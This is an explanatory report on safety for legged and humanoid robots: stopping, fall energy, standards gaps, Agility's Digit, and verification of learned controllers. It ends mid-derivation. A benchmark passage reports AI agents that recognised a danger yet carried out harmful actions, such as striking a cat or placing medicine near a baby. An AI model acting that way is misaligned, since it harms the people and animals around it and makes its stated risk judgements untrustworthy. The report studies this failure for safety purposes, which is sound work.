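Engineers made robot arms safe mainly by making sure they could stop. An arm bolted to the floor stays in place once its power is off and its brakes are on. Designers can therefore respond to an open gate, a broken wire or a software fault in the same way, by cutting the power. Cutting the power to a legged robot can make it fall on someone who was in no danger while it was walking.

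### Keeping people out

The simplest protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. The arm can work at full speed because nobody can reach it. For technicians who have to work inside the fence with the power on, OSHA describes a manual mode. The arm moves only while the technician holds a three-position switch in its middle position, and at no more than 250 millimetres a second, slow enough for a person to get out of the way. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

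Fences also work for humanoids, as long as they allow for a fall. An Agility interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes barriers about waist high. A 1.8-metre-tall robot that tipped over beside one could land partly on the other side, so it would need higher walls or a strip of empty floor next to the barrier.

### Stopping before anyone gets too close

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors. The arm slows down when a person enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner zone. Some arms move away from the person instead. OSHA adds that if safety depends on the arm moving slowly, a separate safety function has to check that it is.

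The inner zone has to be large enough for the arm to stop before the person arrives. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robot arms, gives this formula for the minimum distance:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₕ is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it moves while braking. The other three terms are margins. C allows for how far an arm or hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

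Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily. These inputs are illustrative, and the table leaves out the margins.

| | Robot stops in 0.4 s | Robot stops in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
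| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | ½ × 1 × 1.5 = 0.75 m |
| Minimum distance | about 1.1 m | about 3.4 m |

The shorter time might suit a small arm, and the longer one a walking robot that needs another step or two before it can stand still. Most of the 3.4 metres comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot doesn't help much. At half the speed, with the same stopping time, it would still need about 3 metres. To shrink the zone substantially, the designer has to shorten the stopping time, but a walking robot can't stop instantly in the middle of a stride.

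The formula also assumes that a robot is no longer dangerous once it has stopped. At the minimum distance, the robot stops just short of the person, so it will hit them if it then topples towards them. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, sketches one possible answer, a zone that has a radius equal to the robot's height and changes shape as the robot moves. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, adding that radius to the 3.4 metres gives about 5.2 metres. In a warehouse, someone who steps out from behind a rack two metres away is already well inside that distance.

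### Limiting the force of contact

OSHA describes two ways to limit an arm's power and force so that contact with people is gentle. The manufacturer can build an arm too light and slow to do harm, or put force sensors in the joints and have a safety function stop the arm when it meets resistance. Many installations combine force limiting with separation monitoring, so the arm works fast when nobody is near and slows to a safe contact speed when somebody approaches.

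The limits depend on whether the person can move away. A contact is transient if the arm bumps into someone whose body is free to move, and quasi-static if it traps part of the body against something fixed. OSHA says the limits are meant to avoid pain, and that the robot should not touch the face, temples or throat. It also expects someone to measure the force and pressure of each likely contact before the customer accepts the installation.

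For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons in a trapping contact, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 280 newtons in a brief bump. It also models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, so the force limit can be converted into an energy limit. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes F²/2k of energy. At 280 newtons, that is 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A 160-gram object gains about that much energy when it falls one metre.

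### What a stop does to a balancing robot

Machinery standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to halt the machine but leaves the power on. OSHA describes category 2 as useful for collaborative arms because the arm can restart by itself as soon as the sensors show that everyone has left.

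A robot can stand without active control only if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, which is the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A wheeled robot's support polygon hardly changes and normally stays under its centre of mass. A walking robot's support polygon changes with every step and often isn't under its centre of mass.

If a category 0 stop leaves the joints limp, the robot collapses. Locking the joints with brakes isn't much better, because the rigid robot can still tip over. If its centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor and its toes reach 10 centimetres further forward, it will tip over once it leans forward by about 7 degrees. If the brakes lock in the middle of a stride, it may already be past that point. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers have to assume a locked pose is unstable, even though braked and unpowered is a conventional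 safe state for a fixed arm.

Category 1 is more promising because the robot can sit or kneel before the power goes off. But it can do this only if its motors, battery, sensors and balance software still work, so a broken knee motor may make a controlled stop impossible.

A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing, but it has the same dependence on working parts, and standstill is harder to monitor on a humanoid than on an arm. When an arm is in a monitored standstill, unexpected movement triggers an immediate stop. A humanoid that is standing still constantly makes small movements to keep its balance, so its monitor would have to distinguish harmless swaying from the start of a dangerous movement. If the monitor then cut the power, the robot would fall. Category 2 also cannot serve as the emergency stop, because ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1.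 A legged robot therefore needs a posture in which it can safely rest without power, and enough time to get into it.

Prather and Keller offer a scale for comparing what robots do when somebody presses the emergency stop or the power fails. At level 0 the robot just loses power, and at level 1 it applies its brakes. At level 2 it curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it. At level 3 it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position, ideally with enough reserve power to do so even after losing its main supply. A level 4 robot always moves so that it wouldn't fall on anyone if the power failed. The higher levels offer more protection, but levels 2 and 3 depend on software working correctly during an emergency, and level 4 depends on software planning every ordinary movement correctly beforehand.

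### How much energy does a fall release?

The humanoid models in the data that Prather and Keller use weigh 66 kilograms on average and stand 163 centimetres tall. If such a robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases

66 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 520 joules.

This is more than 300 times the 1.6 joules calculated for a brief bump to the chest. Slowing the robot down, the usual remedy for an arm, wouldn't change the figure, because the energy comes from the robot's height and weight and is there even when a humanoid is standing still.

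The 520 joules is all the energy released in a fall, and the floor and the robot's own structure would normally absorb much of it. Someone brushed by a falling arm might receive very little, but about 0.3 per cent of the total would be enough to reach the chest limit. That limit is meant to prevent pain, so exceeding it doesn't necessarily cause an injury. The ratio of 300 therefore doesn't measure how much more harmful a fall would be than a permitted bump.

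How the robot falls also matters. If it topples stiffly, like a plank, its head should hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, according to simple mechanics. That is nearly 30 times the speed limit for an arm in manual mode. If it folds at the knees and its motors resist the movement, it lands more slowly. An impact from the edge of a metal hand concentrates the force on a smaller area than one from a padded shoulder. Prather and Keller say that nobody yet knows how force and energy would be distributed in contacts with humanoids, because researchers developed the existing limits for single arms.

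The energy figure also leaves out what happens after the fall. A 66-kilogram robot weighs about 650 newtons. If a quarter of that weight rested on a person's chest, the force would be about 160 newtons, above the limit for trapping. Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people among those a robot could trap. They also warn against applying the collaborative limits to chance contacts with bystanders, because the limits are for people deliberately working with the robot.

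The calculation shows that a fall can't be treated as another gentle contact, although it can't predict an injury. A designer has to make falls rare, keep people out of the area where the robot might land, or make the landing much softer. Prather and Keller suggest soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags and, in hazardous areas, overhead gantries.

### What the IEEE group found about stability

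In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides about the group's work, Prather calls stability the number one safety concern with humanoids. According to the report, existing standards don't deal with it because nearly all of them assume that the robot's base is fixed or stable without power. R15.08-1, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, doesn't exclude legged machines, but its stability requirements cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. The standard for personal care robots uses stability tests taken from those for wheelchairs.

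Performance levels, which are based on dangerous failures per hour, also suit legged robots poorly, because a humanoid can fall over with every part working, for example if a trolley bumps it harder than its balance controller can handle. Prather and Keller argue that a success rate for the whole behaviour would be more informative.

Suppose that the electronics that trigger a robot's stop fail dangerously once in 5 million hours, which is within performance level d, and that the sitting movement that follows fails once in 1,000 attempts. If people trigger the stop 20 times a shift, the movement will fail about once every 50 shifts. These figures are invented, but they show how a safety function could have a high performance level while the robot kept falling over.

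There are also existing ways of measuring how close a robot is to falling. One is the instantaneous capture point, the place on the floor where the robot would have to put its foot in order to come to rest. In the simplest model of balance, it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

v × √(h/g),

where v is the forward speed of the centre of mass, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a centre of mass 80 centimetres up, a shove that sets the robot moving at half a metre a second puts the capture point about 14 centimetres ahead. If its toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead, leaning back won't be enough and it has to take a step. Should somebody's foot be in the way, the robot will have to recover some other way or fall.

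Most such measures describe a single moment. Prather and Keller want measures that also predict the next few movements, because a walking robot regularly passes through positions where it couldn't safely stop. They also want the robot to calculate its stability continuously, so it can switch to a safer mode when the margin gets too small, and they want standards to set numerical thresholds. They say current requirements for detecting people near collaborative robots don't come close to setting a target success rate.

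As of September 2025, no published standard contained a test method specifically for humanoids. The group proposed six examples for a robot that picks up, moves and puts down simple loads:

| Proposed test | What happens | What testers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | The robot holds a pose on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces while testers push and pull it | Largest disturbance it withstands, sway, recovery time |
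| Walking | It crosses varied ground and gets past obstacles | Speed, variation in its steps, stumbles and falls, energy use |
| Carrying | It stands and moves with loads of different sizes, weights and balance | Largest load, stability margin, tasks completed, falls |
| Handling objects | It picks up, places or assembles things while keeping its balance | Accuracy, time, stability margin, force limits |
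| Fall recovery | Testers destabilise it or make it fall | Impact forces, rate and time of recovery, final position |
| Human interaction | It hands something to a person or guides them | Interaction forces, stability margin, ratings of comfort and safety |

The fall recovery test is probably the most useful for protecting bystanders, because it measures what happens after a robot loses its balance. Prather and Keller also suggest testing whether a disturbed robot can direct its fall away from people. A robot that rarely falls but always lands on the person who pushed it may be worse than one that falls more often but folds up without hitting anyone.

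A robot that passes all six tests may be able to carry a box, cross a slope and withstand a push separately but not all at once, and there are far too many combinations to test. Prather and Keller acknowledge that nobody has shown that good results in standard tests guarantee good performance at work. They want the controller itself to provide some assurance, for example through a constraint that prevents the robot from starting a step it couldn't recover from. They accept that some falls will still happen.

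The group doesn't think factories should wait for all of this. It recommends gaining more experience with humanoids near people, without entirely blocking their use because dedicated standards are lacking. But the report also says humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. The shows at which humanoids kicked children don't meet this second recommendation, while a supervised trial with trained warehouse staff could meet both.

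### How Digit's safety design changed

These problems appeared one after another as Agility Robotics developed Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that by the third generation, the robot's only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop, which worked only if a person saw the danger and pressed the button in time.

Agility then added an external safety controller, which relied on a communication link to the robot. If the link had problems, Digit fell over. Stopping a fixed arm whenever the safety signal disappears is good practice, since the worst result is usually lost production. With Digit, however, a radio dropout could endanger anyone standing nearby, and Agility acknowledges that the added controller created new risks.

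The next version carried its safety controller on board, a dedicated industrial computer separate from the main control system that can step in if the main software makes a mistake. Agility also added a category 1 stop. After somebody presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt gently without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A lost connection now triggers the same stop. Agility also gave on-site staff a control pendant so that they could intervene.

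According to heise, the safety functions of Digit's onboard controller correspond to performance level d, which makes it very likely that a stop command gets through. The level doesn't measure how often Digit stops without falling when the command arrives halfway through a step and it is carrying a heavy bin. Agility judged that these features were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept the barriers.

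### Digit 5 without the barriers

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work in the open under what the company calls cooperative safety, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses new sensors and AI software to detect people nearby and can respond by stopping or sitting down. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026) adds that the robot has an independent safety controller and can also take evasive action.

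Sitting down is a sensible way for a legged robot to stop. It lowers the centre of mass, so a fall would release less energy, and it may put the robot in a position where it can lose power safely. But if sitting took three seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover nearly five metres before the robot was down. The robot could stop walking first and sit only if the person came closer, but a power failure could still make it fall while it stood balancing.

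A fall by Digit 5 would also be serious. 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) gives its weight as 129 kilograms, almost twice that of the average humanoid in the IEEE report, and its height as 1.81 metres. A drop of 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kilograms and work at heights of up to 2.2 metres. If it can hold a full load that high, dropping the load would release about 490 joules, nearly as much as an average humanoid falling over. A robot that has to sit down quickly therefore also needs a safe way to handle its load.

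The commercial reason for removing the barriers is to save floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, each enclosure covers about 19 square metres. A circle with the illustrative radius of 5.2 metres covers about 85. Unlike an enclosure, the circle would be open to people, but the robot would have to stop each time someone entered. In a busy aisle, Digit might spend much of its shift standing or sitting. Shorter stops would help, and so would slower walking if it shortened the stops.

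Sensors on the robot can't detect people around corners. Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics to add protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a person stop the robot instantly and systems that give it information its own sensors can't. For example, a sensor at the end of an aisle could report a person whom Digit can't yet detect. This makes the robot depend on communication again, so it matters a great deal that a lost link should now lead to a controlled stop rather than a fall.

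### What independent assessors have checked

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the earlier Digit passed a field evaluation by an OSHA-recognised laboratory at one customer's e-commerce warehouse. Such evaluations look at mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards on site. Agility calls Digit "regulatory-approved" as a result, which is generous, because OSHA recognised the laboratory but did not approve the robot, and Agility itself notes that these evaluations apply only to a particular site. The Digit evaluated also worked behind barriers.

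Digit 5's key functions had not yet been certified in June 2026. Its human detection runs on an NVIDIA computer, and Agility planned to use NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. Controls, Drives & Automation describes this as a step before final third-party certification, and NVIDIA (2026) also says the laboratory helps partners prepare for it. Bloomberg's report on the launch in September mentions no certificate. Early customers are due to get the robot in mid-2027, so Agility has some time left, but it can't yet certify Digit 5 to a finished standard for balancing robots because ISO 25785-1 is still in development.

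The Agility interviewee's remark to McKinsey about cooperative safety, "we have solved it", goes further than the public evidence. A certificate for the safety controller would cover the reliability of the stop command, and one for the detector would have to account for people its learned software fails to detect. Customers would also need to know how long a loaded Digit 5 takes to stop and sit, how often it falls while doing so, and where it lands if the power fails before it sits.

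## Why are learned controllers hard to verify?

Learned controllers are hard to verify because engineers cannot write down exactly what they must do or calculate how often their parts will fail. Engineers can do both for the stop function of a fenced robot arm, so they can verify it. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the hardest to verify because one trained system handles everything from the camera image to the planned movement.

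### From camera images to movements

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe a fairly simple VLA from Microsoft Research Asia that controls one or two arms. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The controller receives up to four images: the current views from a main camera and from a camera on each wrist, and the main camera's view from one second earlier. It also receives the instruction as text and the current positions of the grippers.
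2. A vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to words, converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers.
3. A second network starts with random numbers and uses those lists to refine them, in ten passes, into a plan.
4. The plan covers the next 30 time steps. For each arm, every step consists of ten numbers: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for how far it is open.
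5. Ordinary control software converts the gripper positions into joint movements. The robot carries out some or all of the plan, and the cycle starts again with new images.

CogACT2 produces a plan in 93 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, but a robot doesn't necessarily replan that often. The controller in *Leap-VLA* (2026) replanned every half second in one set of tests. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second moves 80 centimetres.

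None of the ten numbers is a safety limit. Liang and colleagues left joint angles out of the plan because joints differ so much between robots. The network can therefore output a position that the arm can't reach, and other software has to catch the error. The plan also doesn't specify where the elbow goes or how close the arm may come to a person. Neither the inputs nor the outputs include contact force, though a gripper resting on a hand may look much the same on camera as one crushing it. The network may well tend to avoid obstacles because the demonstrators did, but nothing in the cycle enforces this.

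Training doesn't add the missing limits. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, give the usual training objective:

loss = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

Here aₜ is the movement the demonstrator made at time t, o≤ₜ is everything the cameras and sensors had recorded by then, and l is the instruction. π is the probability the network assigns to that movement, and E is the average over all demonstrations. Training minimizes the loss, which measures only how closely the network matches the demonstrations. A two-centimetre error therefore adds about the same amount to the loss whether the robot hits someone's hand or moves through empty air.

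About a sixth of CogACT2's training examples are made from still images rather than recorded movements. Software places a virtual arm in the image and calculates a path from the shapes of the objects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such a path isn't evidence that the movement would physically work.

### No complete list of what the robot must not do

Verification needs a specification to check against. For some hazards, an engineer can write one, such as "never move forward when the distance sensor reads less than half a metre". Writing a specification for a robot that does housework is much harder.

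Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tried to list household hazards systematically for the LBJ-Bench benchmark. They collected 57 candidate types of hazard from housing and product safety standards and insurance surveys. Only 17 remained after they merged duplicates and removed hazards that a robot arm couldn't cause or their simulator couldn't represent, such as gas leaks and chemical burns. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) divides the subject differently, into 13 categories including excessive force, intrusion into forbidden areas and contradictory instructions. Both lists are sensible, but a robot could satisfy both and still do something dangerous that neither covers.

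Even a hazard on the list needs a precise definition. In LBJ-Bench, one fire hazard occurs when a burner is on and a tissue box rests on it. The simulator can check this because it stores the position of every object. A real robot has only camera images, and nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a tissue box on a lit burner.

### More situations than anyone can test

The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but even the realistic ones are too numerous to test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies simulated tasks using 416 extra objects and 950 background textures. Adding one object and changing one texture gives 395,200 versions of a single task. At 30 seconds a trial, a real robot would need about four and a half months to try each version once. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey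 of roughly 150 works on checking robot controllers, also describes real-robot trials as too slow for large-scale sampling.

Testers therefore have to sample, and a sample supports a general conclusion only if performance doesn't change abruptly between the tested cases. With VLAs it often does. Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The benchmark they built from this work has 10,030 tasks. These are some of the original success rates, in per cent:

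| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance or well round to the side. A factory could avoid the problem by bolting the camera down, but a home robot with a camera on its head can't, because its view changes whenever it moves.

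Testing each change separately isn't enough either. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair, and it consistently did worse than the separate results would predict.

A good score under normal conditions also doesn't show which changes will make a controller fail more often. *RawVLA* (2026) compares two VLAs that each completed just under 98 per cent of the normal LIBERO tasks. After one change to image contrast, one still completed 96.5 per cent and the other 15.5 per cent. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) likewise finds that a model's rank on the normal tasks is a poor guide to its robustness.

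Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but camera position matters on real robots too. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained with several camera views completed a headphone-stand task in only 5 of 30 trials when the camera was in a new position. A method designed to fix this raised the number of successes to 14. With the same method, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a laptop-lid task, so the difficulty depends heavily on the task.

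### How good are the newest models?

Scores have risen quickly. After fine-tuning on the benchmarks' training data, CogACT2 reaches 99.4 per cent on LIBERO and 94.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, the best results in Liang and colleagues' comparisons. It is therefore hard to argue now that VLAs can't cope with the changes that caused most models to fail in 2025. But CogACT2 scores only 63.2 per cent on LIBERO-Pro, which varies the tasks in other ways, and that is also the best result in the comparison. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes building towers and packing boxes with two arms, the best model, VPP2, succeeds 32.3 per cent of the time and CogACT2 26.5 per cent.

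These figures measure task completion rather than safety. A run may count as a success even if the robot knocks over a candle while reaching for a cup, and a failure such as stopping short of the cup can be harmless. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) looked only at successful runs. With the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time on one group of LIBERO tasks and VLANeXt 68.0 per cent. But π0.5's successful runs took 22.5 per cent longer than usual and were 24.1 per cent jerkier, while both measures changed by less than 5 per cent for VLANeXt. In one successful run, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again, which would matter to a person standing nearby but doesn't show in the success rate.

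### Does the instruction control the movement?

In Fei and colleagues' tests, rewording the instruction did relatively little damage to performance. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, it tended to carry out the original task, and its success rate fell almost to zero. Apparently it had learned what people usually do in that scene and was largely ignoring the words, so its tolerance of rewording is not reassuring.

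Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested more directly whether a model's movements depend on its instructions. They kept the image and the robot's position fixed, changed only the object named in the instruction, and compared the next movement. They counted a change only if it was larger than 95 per cent of the changes caused by harmless rewording. In 600 swaps, the movement of OpenVLA, an older open model, changed by that much 6.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 5 per cent expected from rewording alone. The figure for Octo, another model, was 42.7 per cent. When the instruction was blank, impossible or otherwise invalid, OpenVLA still made nearly the original movement in 92.7 per cent of cases.

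A supervisor can't rely on "don't touch that" as a safety measure if the controller behaves like this. Newer models follow instructions better, though unevenly. In Liang and colleagues' own test of instructions, CogACT2 chose the right action every time but stacked objects in the requested order in only 10.8 per cent of trials, and no other model exceeded 15 per cent. Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in VLAs to make robots behave dangerously, and much of Li and colleagues' survey covers this threat.

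### Recognising that an action is dangerous

Some instructions are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. LBJ-Bench has 91 simulated scenes in which completing the task always causes harm, so the only safe response is not to do it. For example, the instruction may be to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Another 12 scenes require similar actions with nothing at risk, to check that a model can do them and doesn't refuse everything.

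Chang and colleagues tested eight VLAs and twelve agents. An agent here is a general-purpose vision-language model that controls the arm by choosing commands such as "pick" and "place". Each agent received three versions of the instruction for every dangerous scene, or 273 trials. In a separate test, the researchers showed it the same scenes and asked only whether following the instruction would be risky. The table gives percentages for some of the models:

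| Model | Answered "risky" when asked | Refused | Failed some other way | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | not tested | 0.0 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| π0.5 after extra training | not tested | 0.0 | 65.4 | 34.6 |

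GPT-6 Luna identified the risk correctly more often than the best two agents, but caused harm in nearly two-thirds of its trials. Written questions about safety would therefore be a poor test of how safely a robot acts. In the microwave scene, GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it.

The agents did worst when the danger was visible only in the image, causing harm in 49.7 per cent of those trials. The rate fell to 25.2 per cent when the original instruction stated the harm outright, such as by asking them to put a knife on a baby. Reminding the agents that the people and animals were living beings is easy and worth doing, but it only reduced harm across all the scenes from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent.

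"Harm" means that the simulator reached a dangerous arrangement, such as medicine within a baby's reach, whether or not an injury would follow. The harm rates can't rank the models by safety, because a model that fails at most tasks causes little harm. Qwen3-VL caused the least harm of any agent, but only because it failed at nearly everything. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses this by pairing each unsafe scene with a safe one that needs the same movement. If a model can do the safe version but not the unsafe one, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

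### Long tasks and later updates

Small errors accumulate over a long job. *RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for an agent that takes over after a robot has failed. If each round of observing, deciding and acting succeeds with probability q, a job of n rounds succeeds with probability qⁿ. When q is 99 per cent, a 20-round job succeeds 82 per cent of the time and a 100-round job only 37 per cent.

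The formula assumes that rounds are independent, which may be too optimistic for a VLA. After an error, the next movement starts with the arm somewhere the demonstrators never put it. In Fei and colleagues' tests, starting the arm in a different pose cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent, which suggests how much this can matter. Testing each step only from its normal starting position would miss the problem.

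The robot itself also changes over months of use. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list gradual drift in calibration and clock synchronisation among the barriers to running such models reliably on robots' own computers. They add that overheating and competition for memory can delay the controller's output. According to *RobustVLA* (2025), even small calibration errors and delays can lead to large failures later in a task. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), delayed actions reduced models' success rates to slightly less than half of normal on average.

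Learned controllers are also harder to verify after a software update. With a programmed robot, an engineer can often show that a change to the gripper code does not affect the rest of the code. Retraining can alter numbers throughout a network, so it is much harder to tell which old test results still apply. When Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more varied examples, its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a different starting pose.

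An update that improves a robot's skills can also make it more dangerous. Chang and colleagues gave π0.5 extra training on demonstrations that contained no hazards. It completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate also rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent, because it had become better at doing whatever it was told. The earlier harm rate was lower because the robot was less capable, so a maker could not have relied on that rate after the update.

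### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined range, including ones nobody thought to test. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question for a network N as

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

A verifier checks whether any input x that meets condition P makes the network produce a bad output, as defined by Q. If it finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network is correct for every input that meets P.

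Take a tiny network that limits a robot's speed. It has two inputs: w, the speed that a larger controller requests, from 0 to 1 metre a second, and d, the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. It calculates

a = max(0, w)

b = max(0, w − d)

speed = a − b

The property to prove is that the speed is at most 0.5 whenever d is at most 0.5. A quick method is to calculate the ranges of a and b separately. Each can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so this method only shows that the speed is at most 1, which is too loose to prove the property. Splitting the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases does prove it. If w is no greater than d, then b is 0 and the speed is w, which is at most 0.5. If w is greater than d, then b is w − d, so the speed is w − (w − d) = d, which is also at most 0.5.

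If training had produced a − 0.9b instead, the verifier would find a counterexample. With w at 1 and d at 0.5, the speed would be 0.55.

The proof doesn't show that the distance sensor is accurate, that the brakes work or that half a metre a second is slow enough, so the rest of the safety case has to cover these points.

Verification is difficult because every unit like b can double the number of cases, so a network with 64 of them could have up to 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 billion billion. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds that rule out many at once, but the work still grows very quickly with the size of the network.

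The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows what kinds of networks the tools can attempt to verify. It grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 in 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks range from small ones for aircraft collision avoidance to vision transformers, which many VLAs use to process images, and the image classifier VGG-16. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters. CogACT2 has 2.4 billion, roughly 17 times as many, and part of it runs ten times for each plan.

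The properties being verified are also often narrow. A typical one for an image classifier is that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will alter its label. Such a proof wouldn't cover moving the camera a few centimetres, which can change a large share of the pixels by a lot. Many tools also model exact arithmetic, while real computers round, and Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change results very close to a limit.

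A robot's movements also affect what its camera records next, so a proof about one output doesn't cover a whole task. When a controller's inputs are a few numbers, such as position and speed, some tools can follow all possible states of the machine step by step. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that cameras make this harder because a small range of positions produces a wide range of possible images, and the calculated range of movements then becomes too broad to prove much. Corsi and colleagues conclude that existing verification tools are far from able to handle vision-language-action models (VLAs).

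### Verifying something smaller instead

Corsi and colleagues leave the large network unverified and instead prove a property of a small safety network that chooses the robot's movement. The large network interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to the safety network, which has two layers of 32 units. The safety network also receives simple measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner. The property must hold for every list that the large network could send. The proof for the speed limiter above likewise holds for any requested speed between 0 and 1, however the larger controller arrived at it.

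*LEAP* (2026) applies a related idea to each action. An AI agent writes only the constraints the action must meet, and a solver that uses no AI model then works out the action. Before the robot moves, a verifier checks the action against a set of valid actions defined in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Runtime monitors also use a simple component to limit a complicated one.

This reply is strong for hazards that simple sensors can detect, such as collisions, excessive speed and leaving a permitted area. Nobody has to understand how a VLA works to show that it can't make the arm exceed a speed limit. The reply is weaker for a robot that has to keep its balance, because the simple component needs a safe movement to substitute, and stopping may not be safe.

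Distance sensing is weakest as a safeguard where the danger depends on what an object is. The agents in LBJ-Bench caused harm most often in the poisoning scenes, in 61.1 per cent of trials. A distance sensor could stop the arm from hitting a baby, but it wouldn't detect the danger in putting a bottle of medicine within the baby's reach.

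## How much operation without injury would show that a robot is safe?

When engineers can't prove that a robot is safe, they can run it and count the injuries. But injuries are rare, so even a fairly dangerous robot may work for months without hurting anyone. A short calculation gives the strongest safety claim that a record without injuries can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a robot injures people at an average rate of λ per hour. Divide its working time into very short intervals. The chance of getting through each one without an injury is slightly below 1, and multiplying those chances together gives the chance of a clean record over T hours:

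P(no injuries) = e^(−λT)

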